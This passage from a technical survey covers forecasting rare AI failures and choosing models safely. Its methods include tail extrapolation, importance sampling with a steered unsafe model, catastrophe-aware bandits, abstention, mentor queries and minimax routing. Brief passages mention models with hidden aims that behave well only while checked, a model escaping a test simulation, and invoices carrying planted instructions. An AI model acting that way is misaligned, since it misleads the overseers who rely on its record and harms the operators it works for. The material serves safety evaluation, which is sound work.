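Forecasts for three newer models based on 100,000 of these conversations were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent private data. Predictions from WildChat about which of two models would do better in a category were right 63.9% of the time, which is better than guessing, but an operator relying on them would still choose the wrong model more than one time in three.

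Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five models and 19 categories. They found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. WildChat conversations also revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at close to its real rate, although they were years older than the model and the behaviour was new with it.

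Estimates based on WildChat conversations are much less useful for tasks that involve tools or long stretches of work. For the six categories most connected with such tasks, Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger than for the others. This isn't surprising, since about two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

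Anyone can use a public collection such as WildChat to test models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. Eleven of the models also had ratings from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial conversations to look for high-stakes misbehaviour, and the WildChat and Petri rankings of those eleven almost matched.

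Sheahan and Carroll point out that both rankings may mostly reflect common failures, such as made-up facts and poor judgment about when to refuse. They don't know whether that is the right explanation or whether ordinary chats can reveal how models behave when the stakes are high. Until somebody finds out, an operator shouldn't treat a good score on WildChat as evidence that severe failures are rare.

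### Forecasting from near misses

A test in which nothing goes wrong can still show how close a model came to failing. A model can give different replies to the same prompt, so one that refuses a dangerous request once may occasionally comply with it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the probability that it complies the prompt's elicitation probability, p. If a test samples only one reply per prompt, the model will probably pass both on a prompt with p of one in a thousand and on one with p of one in a billion, but the first prompt is much more worrying.

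Their method uses the riskiest prompts in a small test to predict the riskiest prompt in a large deployment. It first converts each elicitation probability into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The logarithms are natural, and a higher score means a higher risk. Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. Jones and colleagues assume that, among the riskiest prompts,

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

where a is negative. This is the log-linear tail: on a graph of log S against the score, the riskiest prompts lie on a straight line. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. It says that, under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns, and one of these, the Gumbel, gives a straight line.

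The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. In a deployment of n prompts, the riskiest should have roughly the score that one prompt in n exceeds. Setting S equal to 1/n and solving for the score gives the forecast:

ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a

The corresponding probability is p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

Suppose an operator tests 1,000 prompts. The riskiest has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, and the tenth riskiest has 1 in a million. If the operator collected one reply to each prompt, the test would almost certainly show no failures. The two scores are −2.22 and −2.63. About one prompt in 1,000 reaches the higher score, and about one in 100 reaches the lower. A line through just these two points, to keep the arithmetic short, has a = −5.68 and b = −19.52. For a deployment of 100,000 prompts, log n is 11.51, so

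ψ = −(11.51 − 19.52) / (−5.68) = −1.41

This corresponds to a probability of about 1.7%, so the riskiest of the 100,000 prompts is expected to produce a harmful reply about once in 60 attempts. The riskiest prompt in the test would do so only once in 10,000.

Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high because they give false reassurance. The method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

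A tenfold error is still large for someone choosing between models. If an operator's estimate of how often B fails severely could be ten times too high or too low, their estimate of the expected loss from those failures could be anywhere from 5 cents to $5 a task. A's failure payoff is 10 cents, so the estimate wouldn't show which model was better.

Besides the riskiest prompt, the operator needs to know the average risk over all prompts, because a failure payoff depends on it. Many small risks can add up even if no single prompt is very dangerous, so Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one reply in the whole deployment would be harmful. With 1,000 test prompts, these forecasts were wrong by a factor of about 20 on average.

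### Why the forecast can be too low

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, worked out where the errors in this method come from. For the riskiest prompt in a deployment, they show that

forecast score − actual score = rank term + curvature term − occupancy term

plus a remainder that is usually small.

The rank term comes from chance. The method treats the riskiest of 1,000 test prompts as a one-in-1,001 prompt, but it might really be a one-in-300 or a one-in-5,000 prompt. This error has the same distribution for every model, apart from its scale. With ten points placed on the graph in the usual way, the error makes the forecast too high on average.

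The curvature term appears when the tail bends, and how it bends depends on the model. The forecast is too low if scores climb faster than the line as prompts become rarer, and too high if they level off.

The occupancy term is probably the most worrying for an operator. It arises when a rare, risky type of prompt occurs in deployment but not in the test, and it always lowers the forecast. In the example above, suppose that one prompt in 20,000 has an unusual format that makes the model comply with harmful requests half the time. The test of 1,000 prompts has about a 5% chance of including one, while the deployment of 100,000 will include about five. The line could fit all the ordinary prompts perfectly and forecast a highest risk of 1.7% when the true highest risk is 50%.

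A better curve would not solve this problem. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that if a model's scores on common inputs carry little information about its scores on rare ones, no forecaster using only the common inputs can predict how the model will score on the rare ones.

They also took real prompts labeled toxic from WildChat and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one case, which they chose to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

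These results look much worse than those of Jones and colleagues, and the prompts may be part of the reason. Jones and colleagues used a language model to generate the prompts for each substance, while the WildChat prompts came from many different people and were probably more varied. A test is more likely to miss a dangerous kind of prompt when the prompts are more varied.

Schwarzer and Niekum train the model so that its failures become easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test and a large simulated deployment, and adjust the model so that the forecast from the test matches the highest scores in the deployment. In a game where a language model had to keep a password secret, this training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60.

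The training needs a safeguard against changes that increase risk, because a model can become more predictable by becoming worse. When Schwarzer and Niekum left the safeguard out, the forecasts improved, but the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 0.11 to more than 0.5. They have tried the method only on models with up to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. An operator who rents a model from another company usually can't retrain it this way.

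Operators can estimate how much their tests have missed. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) adapt a method that biologists can use to estimate how many animals belong to species they haven't seen yet. If many kinds of failure have appeared only once in testing, there are probably other kinds that haven't appeared yet. Their algorithm calculates an upper limit on the probability that the next task will produce a new kind of failure. The limit remains valid even if developers check it after every test and stop testing as soon as they like the result.

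The expected loss also depends on how much each failure costs. Even if the upper limit on the probability of an unseen failure is 1 in 10,000 per task, failures that cost $100,000 each could add as much as $10 to the expected loss per task.

### Testing where failures are likely

Testers can also look for failures, for instance by writing prompts designed to trick the model. This can expose problems that random tests would miss, but it doesn't show how often those problems will occur. A model that fails on half of the trick prompts may hardly ever fail in normal use.

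In importance sampling, the tester makes failures more likely, then corrects the estimate by giving each failure less weight according to how much more likely the test made it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to estimate how often a model gives a harmful reply to a particular request.

Testing only one reply per request can miss many of the requests that a model will sometimes answer harmfully. Researchers gave 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B gave only their most likely reply, each responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 replies per request, Llama had responded harmfully at least once to 74.0% of them and Qwen to 63.9%. The single-reply test would have made the two models seem equally safe, but the larger test required more than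 three million replies from each model.

To reduce that number, Angell and colleagues make an unsafe version of the model. They record its internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, calculate the average difference, and add this difference to the activity while the model is writing. They can also blend the unsafe version with the original, or switch back to the original after the first few words, which makes the estimates more reliable. They then sample replies from the unsafe version and calculate

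estimated rate = average of [ h(x) × p(x) / q(x) ]

Here h(x) is 1 if a judge classifies the reply x as harmful and 0 otherwise, p(x) is the probability that the original model would write x, and q(x) is the probability that the unsafe version would.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 tries and the unsafe version once in ten. For simplicity, assume every harmful reply is 1,000 times more likely under the unsafe version. Among 500 replies from that version, about 50 will be harmful, and each counts as 1/1,000 of a failure. The estimated rate for the original model is 50 ÷ 1,000 ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000, which matches its true rate. A tester who sampled 500 replies from the original model instead would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful ones.

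In their experiments, Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies than ordinary sampling to get matching estimates. Five hundred replies were enough to estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000. The method also worked for estimating how often models make things up or flatter the user.

This method depends on the unsafe version failing in the same ways as the original. If the original sometimes gives a kind of harmful reply that the unsafe version almost never gives, 500 samples will probably contain none, and the estimate will be too low. Building an unsafe version this way also requires access to the model's internals, which most customers of AI companies don't have.

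Each estimate also applies to only one wording of a request. Angell and colleagues found that an innocent rewording could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. An operator would therefore have to estimate the risk for many requests and combine the results, but could still miss a rare, dangerous kind of request. Schwarzer and Niekum add that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous even during a test.

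### Bandit learning with catastrophes

The methods so far estimate how often a model fails. *Online Learning 2*, a forum post describing an idea of Jessica Taylor's, uses importance sampling to choose among models. In the first phase, exploration, the learner can try any model and see its catastrophes without any real harm, because they happen in a simulation or because human overseers only evaluate what the model would have done. In the second phase, the learner has to commit to one model for deployment, and only the regret from that choice counts.

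In each situation, a model earns an ordinary reward of at most b, and a catastrophe costs 1/τ. The number τ (the Greek letter tau) expresses how much risk the operator will tolerate. If b is 1 and τ is 1/100,000, one catastrophe cancels out the rewards from 100,000 perfect tasks. The payoff is

R − C/τ

where R is the ordinary reward and C is 1 if there is a catastrophe and 0 if there isn't.

Suppose the learner wants to find a model whose average payoff is within ε of the best, and to succeed with probability 1 − δ. With K models and a standard bandit algorithm, the number of trials it needs is proportional to

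K × (b + 1/τ)² × ln(1/δ) / ε²

The penalty of 1/τ makes this number enormous because a single trial can change a model's average so much. UCB1 has the same difficulty with losses of up to $100,000. When b is 1 and τ is 1/100,000, the squared term is about 10 billion. (A more careful analysis would probably replace the square with something closer to 1/τ itself, but that is still a very large number of trials for each model.)

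Taylor's idea is to use a guess about where catastrophes happen. For each model, the learner has a guessed risk distribution, q̂, which assigns high probability to situations in which that model seems likely to cause a catastrophe. It measures ordinary rewards in situations x drawn from the deployment distribution p, and catastrophes in situations x′ drawn from q̂. It then reweights the catastrophes and limits how much any one trial can count against a model:

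payoff in one trial = R(x) − min{ a(b + ε), p(x′)C(x′) / (q̂(x′)τ) }

The number a measures how far wrong the guess may be. The required number of trials is now proportional to

K × (b + a(b + ε))² × ln(1/δ) / ε²

which no longer contains τ. If a is 10 and ε is 0.1, the squared term falls from about 10 billion to 144.

Limiting the penalty doesn't make a dangerous model look acceptable. The post assumes that at least one model never causes a catastrophe, so the best average payoff is at least zero. So a model whose average loss from catastrophes is b + ε or more per task is too bad to choose, with or without the limit. If a model's average loss is smaller than that and the guess is good enough, no trial reaches the limit.

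For the guess to be good enough, it must satisfy

q̂(x) ≥ q(x) / a

for every model and every situation, where q is the true distribution of the situations in which that model causes catastrophes. If a is 10 and a certain situation accounts for 20% of a model's catastrophes, the guess must give that situation a probability of at least 2%. Wasting some tests on harmless situations is fine, but leaving out a dangerous one isn't. Testers who had never thought of the unusual prompt format in the earlier example would give it a probability of zero, and then no value of a would be large enough.

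The post acknowledges that such a guess may be very difficult to find. The learner also has to know what situations will come up in deployment, which is unlikely when the range of tasks is open-ended. The exploration phase has to be harmless too, and it won't be if a model can escape from the simulation. Abstaining from a task might substitute for the model that never causes a catastrophe, provided that leaving the task undone is safe.

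A sequel, *Online Learning 3*, removes the separate test phase and allows an adversary to choose the situations. The learner must decide when to use an exploration step to check for a catastrophe. Its regret and number of exploration steps can both grow more slowly than the number of tasks, so the average regret per task shrinks towards zero. But the learner still needs one option with no risk of catastrophe and estimates of how often to check. Those estimates must never be too low, and their total must not be much too high.

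## Refusing to explore where harm may be irreparable

Tests before release miss some failures, and if one of those is irreparable, an operator who tries the model to see what happens may not be able to try again. Some researchers conclude that a system should not try actions that might cause irreparable harm unless there are other reasons to think they are safe.

Liaw and Plaut illustrate the difficulty with the "Heaven or Hell" problem. A learner has two actions, one leading to unlimited gain and the other to unlimited loss, and can't tell in advance which is which. A patient with two unlabelled bottles, one of medicine and one of poison, faces the same problem on a smaller scale.

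No learner can do better than guess. Suppose the gain and the loss both have size M, and the learner takes the left-hand action with probability q. The learner chooses wrongly with probability 1 − q if the left-hand action is the good one, and with probability q if it is the bad one. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them is ½ or more. A wrong choice yields 2M less than the right one, so in at least one of the two cases the expected regret is at least M, and M can be as large as we like. A single trial would show which action is which, but the trial may itself be disastrous. Taking neither action forgoes the gain, so it also has a regret of M. Any workable method therefore has to assume something more about the world.

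### Thorough explorers and traps

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) drops the usual assumption that a learner can recover from any mistake. It studies asymptotically optimal agents, which eventually do as well as the best policy would from the same position in any environment a computer could simulate.

Such an agent must keep trying every lever, though less and less often. However poor a lever's rewards have been so far, they will improve in some possible environment, and the guarantee has to hold there too. If one lever has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the agent at each pull, the agent's chance of surviving 10,000 pulls of that lever is about 0.005%, and its chance of surviving forever is zero.

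The theorem applies to any event. The event will either happen or become inaccessible, meaning the agent stops getting recognisable opportunities to bring it about. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent can avoid it only by losing the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world always has some way to destroy itself. They assume that no course of action brings nearly the maximum reward forever, since an agent that found one could stop exploring.

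An agent in a trap still counts as optimal by this definition, because the best policy would do just as badly from inside the trap. For example, a payments program that has emptied the company's account could count as optimal from then on.

The theorem covers agents that can't rule out any computable environment, while the operator of an invoice system can rule out many. It also concerns infinite time and doesn't estimate how soon the harm would occur. But UCB1 also keeps exploring, on a smaller scale. A model's confidence width grows slowly while it gets no tasks, so every model eventually gets another one, whatever its record. That is a good reason to ban some actions outright, as Microsoft's engineers did.

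### Commit or abstain

For each task, Liaw and Plaut let the learner either commit, which means letting a model act, or abstain, which is safe because the reward is always zero. The reward for committing is at most 1 but has no lower limit.

Each task is a list of n numbers, like the features that a router uses. A list of zeros represents the most familiar kind of task, on which committing is worthwhile, and tasks farther from it are less familiar. Liaw and Plaut assume that the expected reward for committing changes by at most L per unit of distance between tasks. If L is 2, the expected rewards for two tasks that are 0.1 apart differ by at most 0.2. Tasks arrive independently from one fixed distribution, and the learner sees a noisy reward only when it commits.

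Many bandit algorithms begin by trying every option once, whatever the task. Liaw and Plaut prove that this can make expected regret infinite. This happens, for example, if committing at distance d yields a payoff of 1 − d, and half of all tasks lie at distance 2, a quarter at distance 4, an eighth at distance 8, and so on.

1. At distance 2 the reward is −1, and abstaining would have brought 0, so the regret is 1. This happens half the time and adds ½ to the expected regret.
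2. At distance 4 the regret is 3. This happens a quarter of the time and adds ¾.
3. At distance 8 the regret is 7, which adds ⅞.
4. Every further distance adds nearly 1, and the list never ends, so the total is infinite.

The same argument works for any distribution whose average distance is infinite. It also works if the learner commits only with some fixed probability, or first abstains from a fixed number of tasks, since it learns nothing by abstaining.

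No real operator can lose an infinite amount. If the distances in this example were capped at about a million, the first commitment would lose 20 on average, which is still bad when the best possible gain is 1. The rarest tasks would add at least as much to that total as the most common ones.

Caution also has limits. Suppose that all T tasks lie at distance T, and that L is 1. The learner may then be in a good world, where committing to any of these tasks yields 1, or a bad world, where it yields 1 − T.

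- A learner that never commits misses a gain of 1 on every task in the good world, so its regret there is T.
- A learner that commits even once has a regret of at least T − 1 in the bad world.
- Before its first commitment, the learner has seen nothing that differs between the worlds, so it can't commit in one and hold back in the other.
- If the two worlds are equally likely, its expected regret is therefore at least (T − 1)/2, whatever it does.

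Over 1,000 tasks, the total regret is about 500. The average regret per task stays near ½ however large T becomes, so no method can make it shrink to zero.

Liaw and Plaut conclude that the learner should always abstain in such a case. The proof alone doesn't favour abstaining, because never committing and committing once have almost the same worst-case regret. The better reason to abstain is that an operator who misses a gain is no worse off than before, while one who loses the most that T tasks could earn may go out of business.

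### A learner that stays near familiar tasks

If at least some tasks are familiar, the learner can explore among those. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm works as follows.

1. Draw a trusted region around the most familiar task, with radius ln T.
2. Divide the region into bins, which are small cubes with sides of length T^(−1/(n+2)).
3. If a task falls outside the region, abstain.
4. If it falls inside, take the average reward so far in its bin and add one margin for chance and another for differences between tasks in the same bin. If the result is below zero, the evidence shows harm, and the learner abstains in that bin from then on. Otherwise it commits and records the reward.

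With one feature and a million tasks, the radius is 13.8 and there are about 2,760 bins, each 0.01 wide. If L is 1, a mistake inside the region loses at most about 14, which 14 perfect tasks can make up for. Inside the region, the learner uses an optimistic estimate for each bin, much as UCB1 does for each model. It guards against catastrophe by not exploring past the region's edge.

Liaw and Plaut prove that the expected regret is at most a constant times

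(L + σ²) × T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1) + T × (share of tasks outside the region)

where σ measures the noise. The first part is the cost of learning inside the region, and the second is the gain missed outside it. In the doubling example, one task in eight falls outside when T is a million, and one in sixteen when T is a billion. For any fixed distribution, this share goes to zero as the region grows, so the average regret does too.

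It can take a very long time. With one feature, L + σ² equal to 1 and the constant left out, the first part of the bound is about 1.9 per task over a million tasks. A learner that never commits has an average regret of at most 1 per task, so at this scale the guarantee is weaker than the one for never committing. Over a billion tasks, the first part of the bound falls to about 0.43 per task.

The problem gets much worse with more features. With ten features and a million tasks, the region contains more than 60 quadrillion bins. Unless the tasks cluster tightly, almost all of them fall in bins with no record, and the learner commits because it has no evidence of harm.

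The method wouldn't help with model B from the first example either. That example has only one kind of task, so B's severe failures happen on familiar tasks, inside the trusted region. The proof assumes that catastrophes come from unfamiliar tasks and that results on familiar tasks rarely stray far from their average. A model that fails severely on one familiar task in 200,000 violates the second assumption.

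### What abstaining costs

A reward of zero for abstaining suits tasks where waiting does little harm, such as a refund request that a shop can leave until Monday. It suits an emergency line less well, because failing to respond may itself cause irreparable harm.

Even where abstaining is harmless, a learner can't always tell when to do it. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) proves that, for any α between 0 and 1, a learner can face a sequence of T tasks on which it must make either around T^α wrong answers or around T^(1−α) needless abstentions. Ignoring constants, a learner facing a million tasks with α = ½ makes at least 1,000 of one or the other. With α = ¼, keeping wrong answers below about 32 requires about 32,000 needless abstentions. This is a worst case, and an ordinary stream of customer requests may well be easier.

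Language models can learn to abstain from questions they would get wrong while losing few right answers. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, trained models on mathematics problems with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one, and an intermediate reward for admitting that they didn't know. On AIME, a difficult school competition, the most cautious setting cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% of problems, while right answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

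Assuming the least cautious setting always produced an answer, the most cautious one answered about 18% of problems correctly and declined about 73%. It was still wrong on about a third of the problems it answered. Abstaining sacrificed little here mainly because the model couldn't solve most of the problems anyway.

Training a model to abstain can also go too far. In a maze test with a safe exit, standard methods soon produced an agent that always took the exit whenever the exit's reward was 0.3 or more. Once an agent almost always gives up, it has hardly any successes left to learn from. Arora and colleagues avoid this by maximising

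(1 − c) × log(probability of success) + c × log(probability of no error)

where c is the reward for giving up. The first logarithm falls steeply as success becomes rare, so the training keeps pushing the agent back towards solving the maze. The formula treats all errors alike, however, and the models learned from a great many wrong answers that harmed nobody. It is a way to prepare a model before release, and an operator couldn't use it to learn about irreparable failures in deployment.

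### Asking a mentor

Another way to learn about a dangerous action is to ask someone who already knows. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), the learner can either act or ask a mentor, who shows what they would do in that task. For example, a medical program could ask the supervising doctor.

The payoff for each task is the probability of getting through it without a catastrophe. These probabilities multiply, so a risk of 1 in 10,000 per task leaves a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 tasks. Regret is the mentor's chance of getting through all T tasks minus the learner's. To do well, the learner has to bring its total risk close to the mentor's, whereas a low average would be enough in ordinary bandit theory. The learner never sees the payoffs, because people can observe whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

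Without further assumptions, this is impossible unless the learner keeps asking about a fixed share of tasks. Suppose each task is a number between 0 and 1, and that range is divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky. Knowing which action is safe in one section doesn't help predict which is safe in the next.

A learner that handles a million tasks and asks a mentor for help with 1,000 of them knows the safe action in at most a tenth of the sections. It has to guess in the rest, so it takes the risky action about 450,000 times. If a risky action causes a catastrophe 1 time in 40,000 on average, the learner has about a 1 in 77,000 chance of completing every task without one, while the mentor would have been certain to. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, regret (the gap between the mentor's chance and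 the learner's) approaches 1 as the number of tasks grows, for any learner whose share of requests shrinks to zero.

Their positive result adds the condition that the mentor's way of choosing belongs to a known set of rules that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where mistakes are harmless. They also assume that the mentor's action on one task is nearly as safe on a similar one, with an added risk of at most L times the distance between the two tasks.

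The algorithm gives each candidate rule a weight, and it sometimes asks the mentor at random to see which rules predict the answer. Before taking an action that a rule recommends, it looks for the most similar earlier task on which the mentor took that action. If that task is too different from the current one, it asks the mentor. The random questions limit the number of mistakes, and the similarity check limits how dangerous each one can be. As T grows, the regret and the share of tasks on which the algorithm asks for help both shrink to zero.

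Real actions also affect what happens next. A program that deletes a customer's file changes every later task involving that customer. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the result to this case and require the learner to do useful work as well as stay safe. The main step is quite simple. If the learner's total extra risk of leaving the mentor's course for good is ε, and each of T tasks is worth at most 1, then it loses roughly Tε at most. Their algorithm makes ε shrink like T^(−1/(2n+2)), so regret grows like

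T × T^(−1/(2n+2)) = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

The number of requests grows at the same rate. Leaving out constants and logarithms, here is what that means for a million tasks.

| Features per task | Requests to the mentor | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 3% |
| 10 | 534,000 | 53% |
| 26, as in ParetoBandit | 774,000 | 77% |

Mentors are scarce, and with realistic task descriptions this method would keep them busy for a very long time. A mentor with too many requests may also answer late. If each request costs $0.30, the same as leaving a task undone in the first example, 534,000 requests would cost $160,000, while Model A's failures over the same million tasks would cost only $100,000. The later paper mentions that starting with existing data could significantly reduce the number of requests, which seems realistic for a company with years of records.

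Both papers compare the learner with the mentor, so neither result protects against the mentor's own mistakes. A mentor who causes a catastrophe on average once in a million tasks has a 37% chance of completing a million tasks without one. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better to avoid a use of AI altogether if no mentor for it is almost always safe.

The mentor may not have to be very capable, though. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which is more likely to defer to its mentor when it expects to learn a lot from doing so. In the long run, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor and stops needing help. It outperformed a weak mentor in a simple simulated environment.

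The assumption about similarity is probably the hardest to defend for language tasks. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, one 3 mm wide and the other 3.1 mm. The risk of cancer is probably about the same for both, so what the doctor did for one is a good guide to the other. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, they argue, a good description of the spots would place them far apart. The learner doesn't need the description, but it must measure those distances perfectly, and nobody knows how to build a detector that can.

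"Delete the temporary files" and "Delete all but the temporary files" share most of their words and call for opposite actions. A learner that judged the two requests similar would apply the mentor's answer for one to the other without asking. Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording can also change a model's risk by orders of magnitude. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

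### Staying close to a known baseline

An operator who already has a tolerable model can explore with only what that model allows them to lose. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to try new content on its website but can't afford to fall more than 10% below its current revenue at any time. The current content is the baseline, and the 10% is the slack, written α. After each round, the company calculates a budget:

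budget = reward earned so far − (1 − α) × reward the baseline would have earned

The budget must never fall below zero. Suppose the baseline earns 0.5 a round. With 10% slack, the company must average at least 0.45, so each round on the baseline adds 0.05 to the budget. A trial of something new might earn nothing and take 0.45 from the budget, so the company needs nine rounds on the baseline before its first trial.

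Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, takes the option that UCB1 would choose only if the lowest budget that could plausibly result is zero or more. Otherwise it uses the baseline. They show that this adds regret roughly proportional to K/(αμ₀), where K is the number of new options, α is the slack, and μ₀ is the baseline's average reward. Halving the slack therefore roughly doubles the added regret. They also prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

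Now let model A be the baseline for trying model B, again with 10% slack. A loses $0.10 a task, so the operator accepts a loss of up to $0.11, and every task given to A adds $0.01 to the budget. One severe failure of B costs $100,000. Saving that much takes 10 million tasks, or 83 years at 10,000 tasks a month.

An operator who wants to be certain of staying within budget must save all of it before giving B any tasks. If the operator sets the maximum loss in Conservative UCB to $100,000, the algorithm will wait just as long, because it assumes the worst result that the evidence allows. That is the right decision for B. But the algorithm would treat a new model that never fails severely the same way, so the operator would never find out how good that model was.

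The rule is much looser if the budget applies to expected losses, which is how Wu and colleagues define it when rewards are random. B's expected loss is $0.51 a task, so an operator who knew this could send it one task in 41 and stay at $0.11 on average. Over a million tasks, B would get about 24,400, with about an 11% chance of at least one severe failure. A single severe failure would cost $100,000, ten times the total slack of $10,000, even though the operator had kept expected losses within the budget. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) names health care and investment as fields that may need certainty about losses.

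The method also depends on the baseline being as good as the operator thinks. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) extends the method to tasks described by features, and its basic version assumes that the baseline's expected rewards are known in advance. That assumption is reasonable for clicks on a website after years of use. For severe failures, the budget could be far too optimistic if it relies on a short record in which A had none.

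Returning to the baseline may not restore the budget if the new model has changed the situation. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that using the baseline always builds up the budget in a bandit problem, but may not do so immediately when actions affect later states. If B has corrupted a customer database, A must work with the corrupted records, and its old average of $0.10 a task no longer applies.

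## Choosing for the worst case

Keeping to a trusted baseline is safe only while its record is a good guide to future failures, which it isn't when someone picks tasks to make it fail. Say a shop's refund program has handled 10,000 honest requests with ten mistakes. A fraudster who finds a wording that fools the program will use it every time, and the shop can't tell how often that will work from a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 on honest requests. Learning from use can make this worse because it moves work to whichever model has the best record, so the attacker only has to find a weakness in that one.

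A record can also mislead if the model has aims the operator doesn't know about. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) distinguishes such hidden aims from ordinary error. Better information usually helps a model that only makes mistakes, but a model with other aims can use it to do more harm. If such a model also behaves well while people are checking, its record will look just like a trustworthy model's.

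### Minimax choice

An operator who distrusts the record can use minimax to choose a deployment strategy. For each strategy, the operator works out the highest expected loss that any choice of tasks could cause, then picks the strategy where that loss is lowest.

Suppose two models, G and H, process invoices. Some invoices are plain, and others contain hidden instructions that an attacker planted to trick the model. The operator can't tell them apart in advance. H treats every invoice as suspicious, so it wrongly holds up many plain ones but follows hidden instructions less often than G.

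| Model | Loss on a plain invoice | Loss on a doctored invoice |
|---|---|---|
| G | $1 | $4 |
| H | $3 | $2 |

The worst case is $4 with G and $3 with H, so H is the better single model. A mixed strategy does better than either. If the operator gives G a share q of the invoices at random and H the rest, the expected losses are

plain: 1 × q + 3 × (1 − q) = 3 − 2q

doctored: 4 × q + 2 × (1 − q) = 2 + 2q

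Raising q lowers the loss on plain invoices and raises it on doctored ones. At q = ¼, both losses are $2.50. Using G a quarter of the time therefore caps the expected loss at $2.50 an invoice, even if the attacker knows q.

No strategy can guarantee an average loss below $2.50. If an attacker doctors exactly half of the invoices, the average loss is (1 + 4)/2 = $2.50 with G and (3 + 2)/2 = $2.50 with H, so it is also $2.50 with any mix of the two. In a zero-sum game, where one side's loss is the other's gain, the lowest average loss the operator can guarantee always equals the highest the attacker can force.

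The cap applies only to the average, so a doctored invoice that happens to reach G still costs $4. The cap also fails if attackers can retry without penalty. Someone who submits the same doctored invoice eight times has a 90% chance of reaching G at least once.

Mixing helps here only because the operator can't tell which kind of invoice has arrived. With a reliable detector, the operator would send plain invoices to G and doctored ones to H, and would never lose more than $2 on an invoice of either kind.

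Khalaf, Calmon and colleagues, in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, used votes from Arena to calculate a mix of this kind for real language models. They looked for the random mix that was least likely to lose a vote against any other model. When they pooled all the votes, the result was Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. They then split the votes into four groups by the language of the prompt and maximised the win rate in whichever group was worst. The resulting mix was 36.3% Gemini 2.5 Pro, 29.7% DeepSeek R1, 27.4% Llama 4 Maverick and 6.7% Claude Opus 4.

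The result shows how much an average can hide, but an operator shouldn't copy the mix. A router can detect each prompt's language, so it could send the prompt to the model that handles that language best.

### Learning the losses with EXP3

The operator usually doesn't have a table of losses like the one for G and H. EXP3 (short for "exponential weights for exploration and exploitation"), an algorithm from 1995, doesn't need one. For losses between 0 and 1, it works as follows.

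1. Give every model the same weight.
2. Turn the weights into probabilities by dividing each by the total. Then blend in a small equal share for every model, so that no probability reaches zero.
3. Pick a model at random with these probabilities, give it the task and observe the loss.
4. Divide the loss by the probability of having picked that model. This is its estimated loss for the task. Every other model gets an estimate of zero.
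5. Multiply the chosen model's weight by exp(−ρ × estimated loss), where ρ sets how fast the algorithm reacts.

The division in step 4 corrects for bandit feedback. Suppose a model would lose 0.8 on a task and the algorithm picks it with probability ¼. The estimated loss is 3.2 when the algorithm picks the model and zero otherwise, which averages to 0.8. With ρ = 0.1, an estimate of 3.2 shrinks the model's weight by 27%. If there are two models, this one's chance of getting the next task falls from 25% to about 19%, ignoring the small equal share.

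UCB1 assumes that each model has a fixed average. EXP3 makes no such assumption, and its guarantee holds even if an opponent chooses the losses. With K models and T tasks, its expected regret is at most a constant times

√(K T ln K)

For two models and a million tasks this is about 1,200, ignoring the constant, or roughly a tenth of a percentage point per task.

Regret here means the loss beyond what the single best model would have lost on the tasks that arrived. If a share r of the invoices are plain, G loses 4 − 3r dollars on average and H loses 2 + r. Whatever r is, at least one of these averages is $2.50 or less. An operator who uses EXP3 without having seen the table will therefore lose on average at most $2.50 an invoice, the minimax figure, plus an amount that shrinks towards zero as more invoices arrive.

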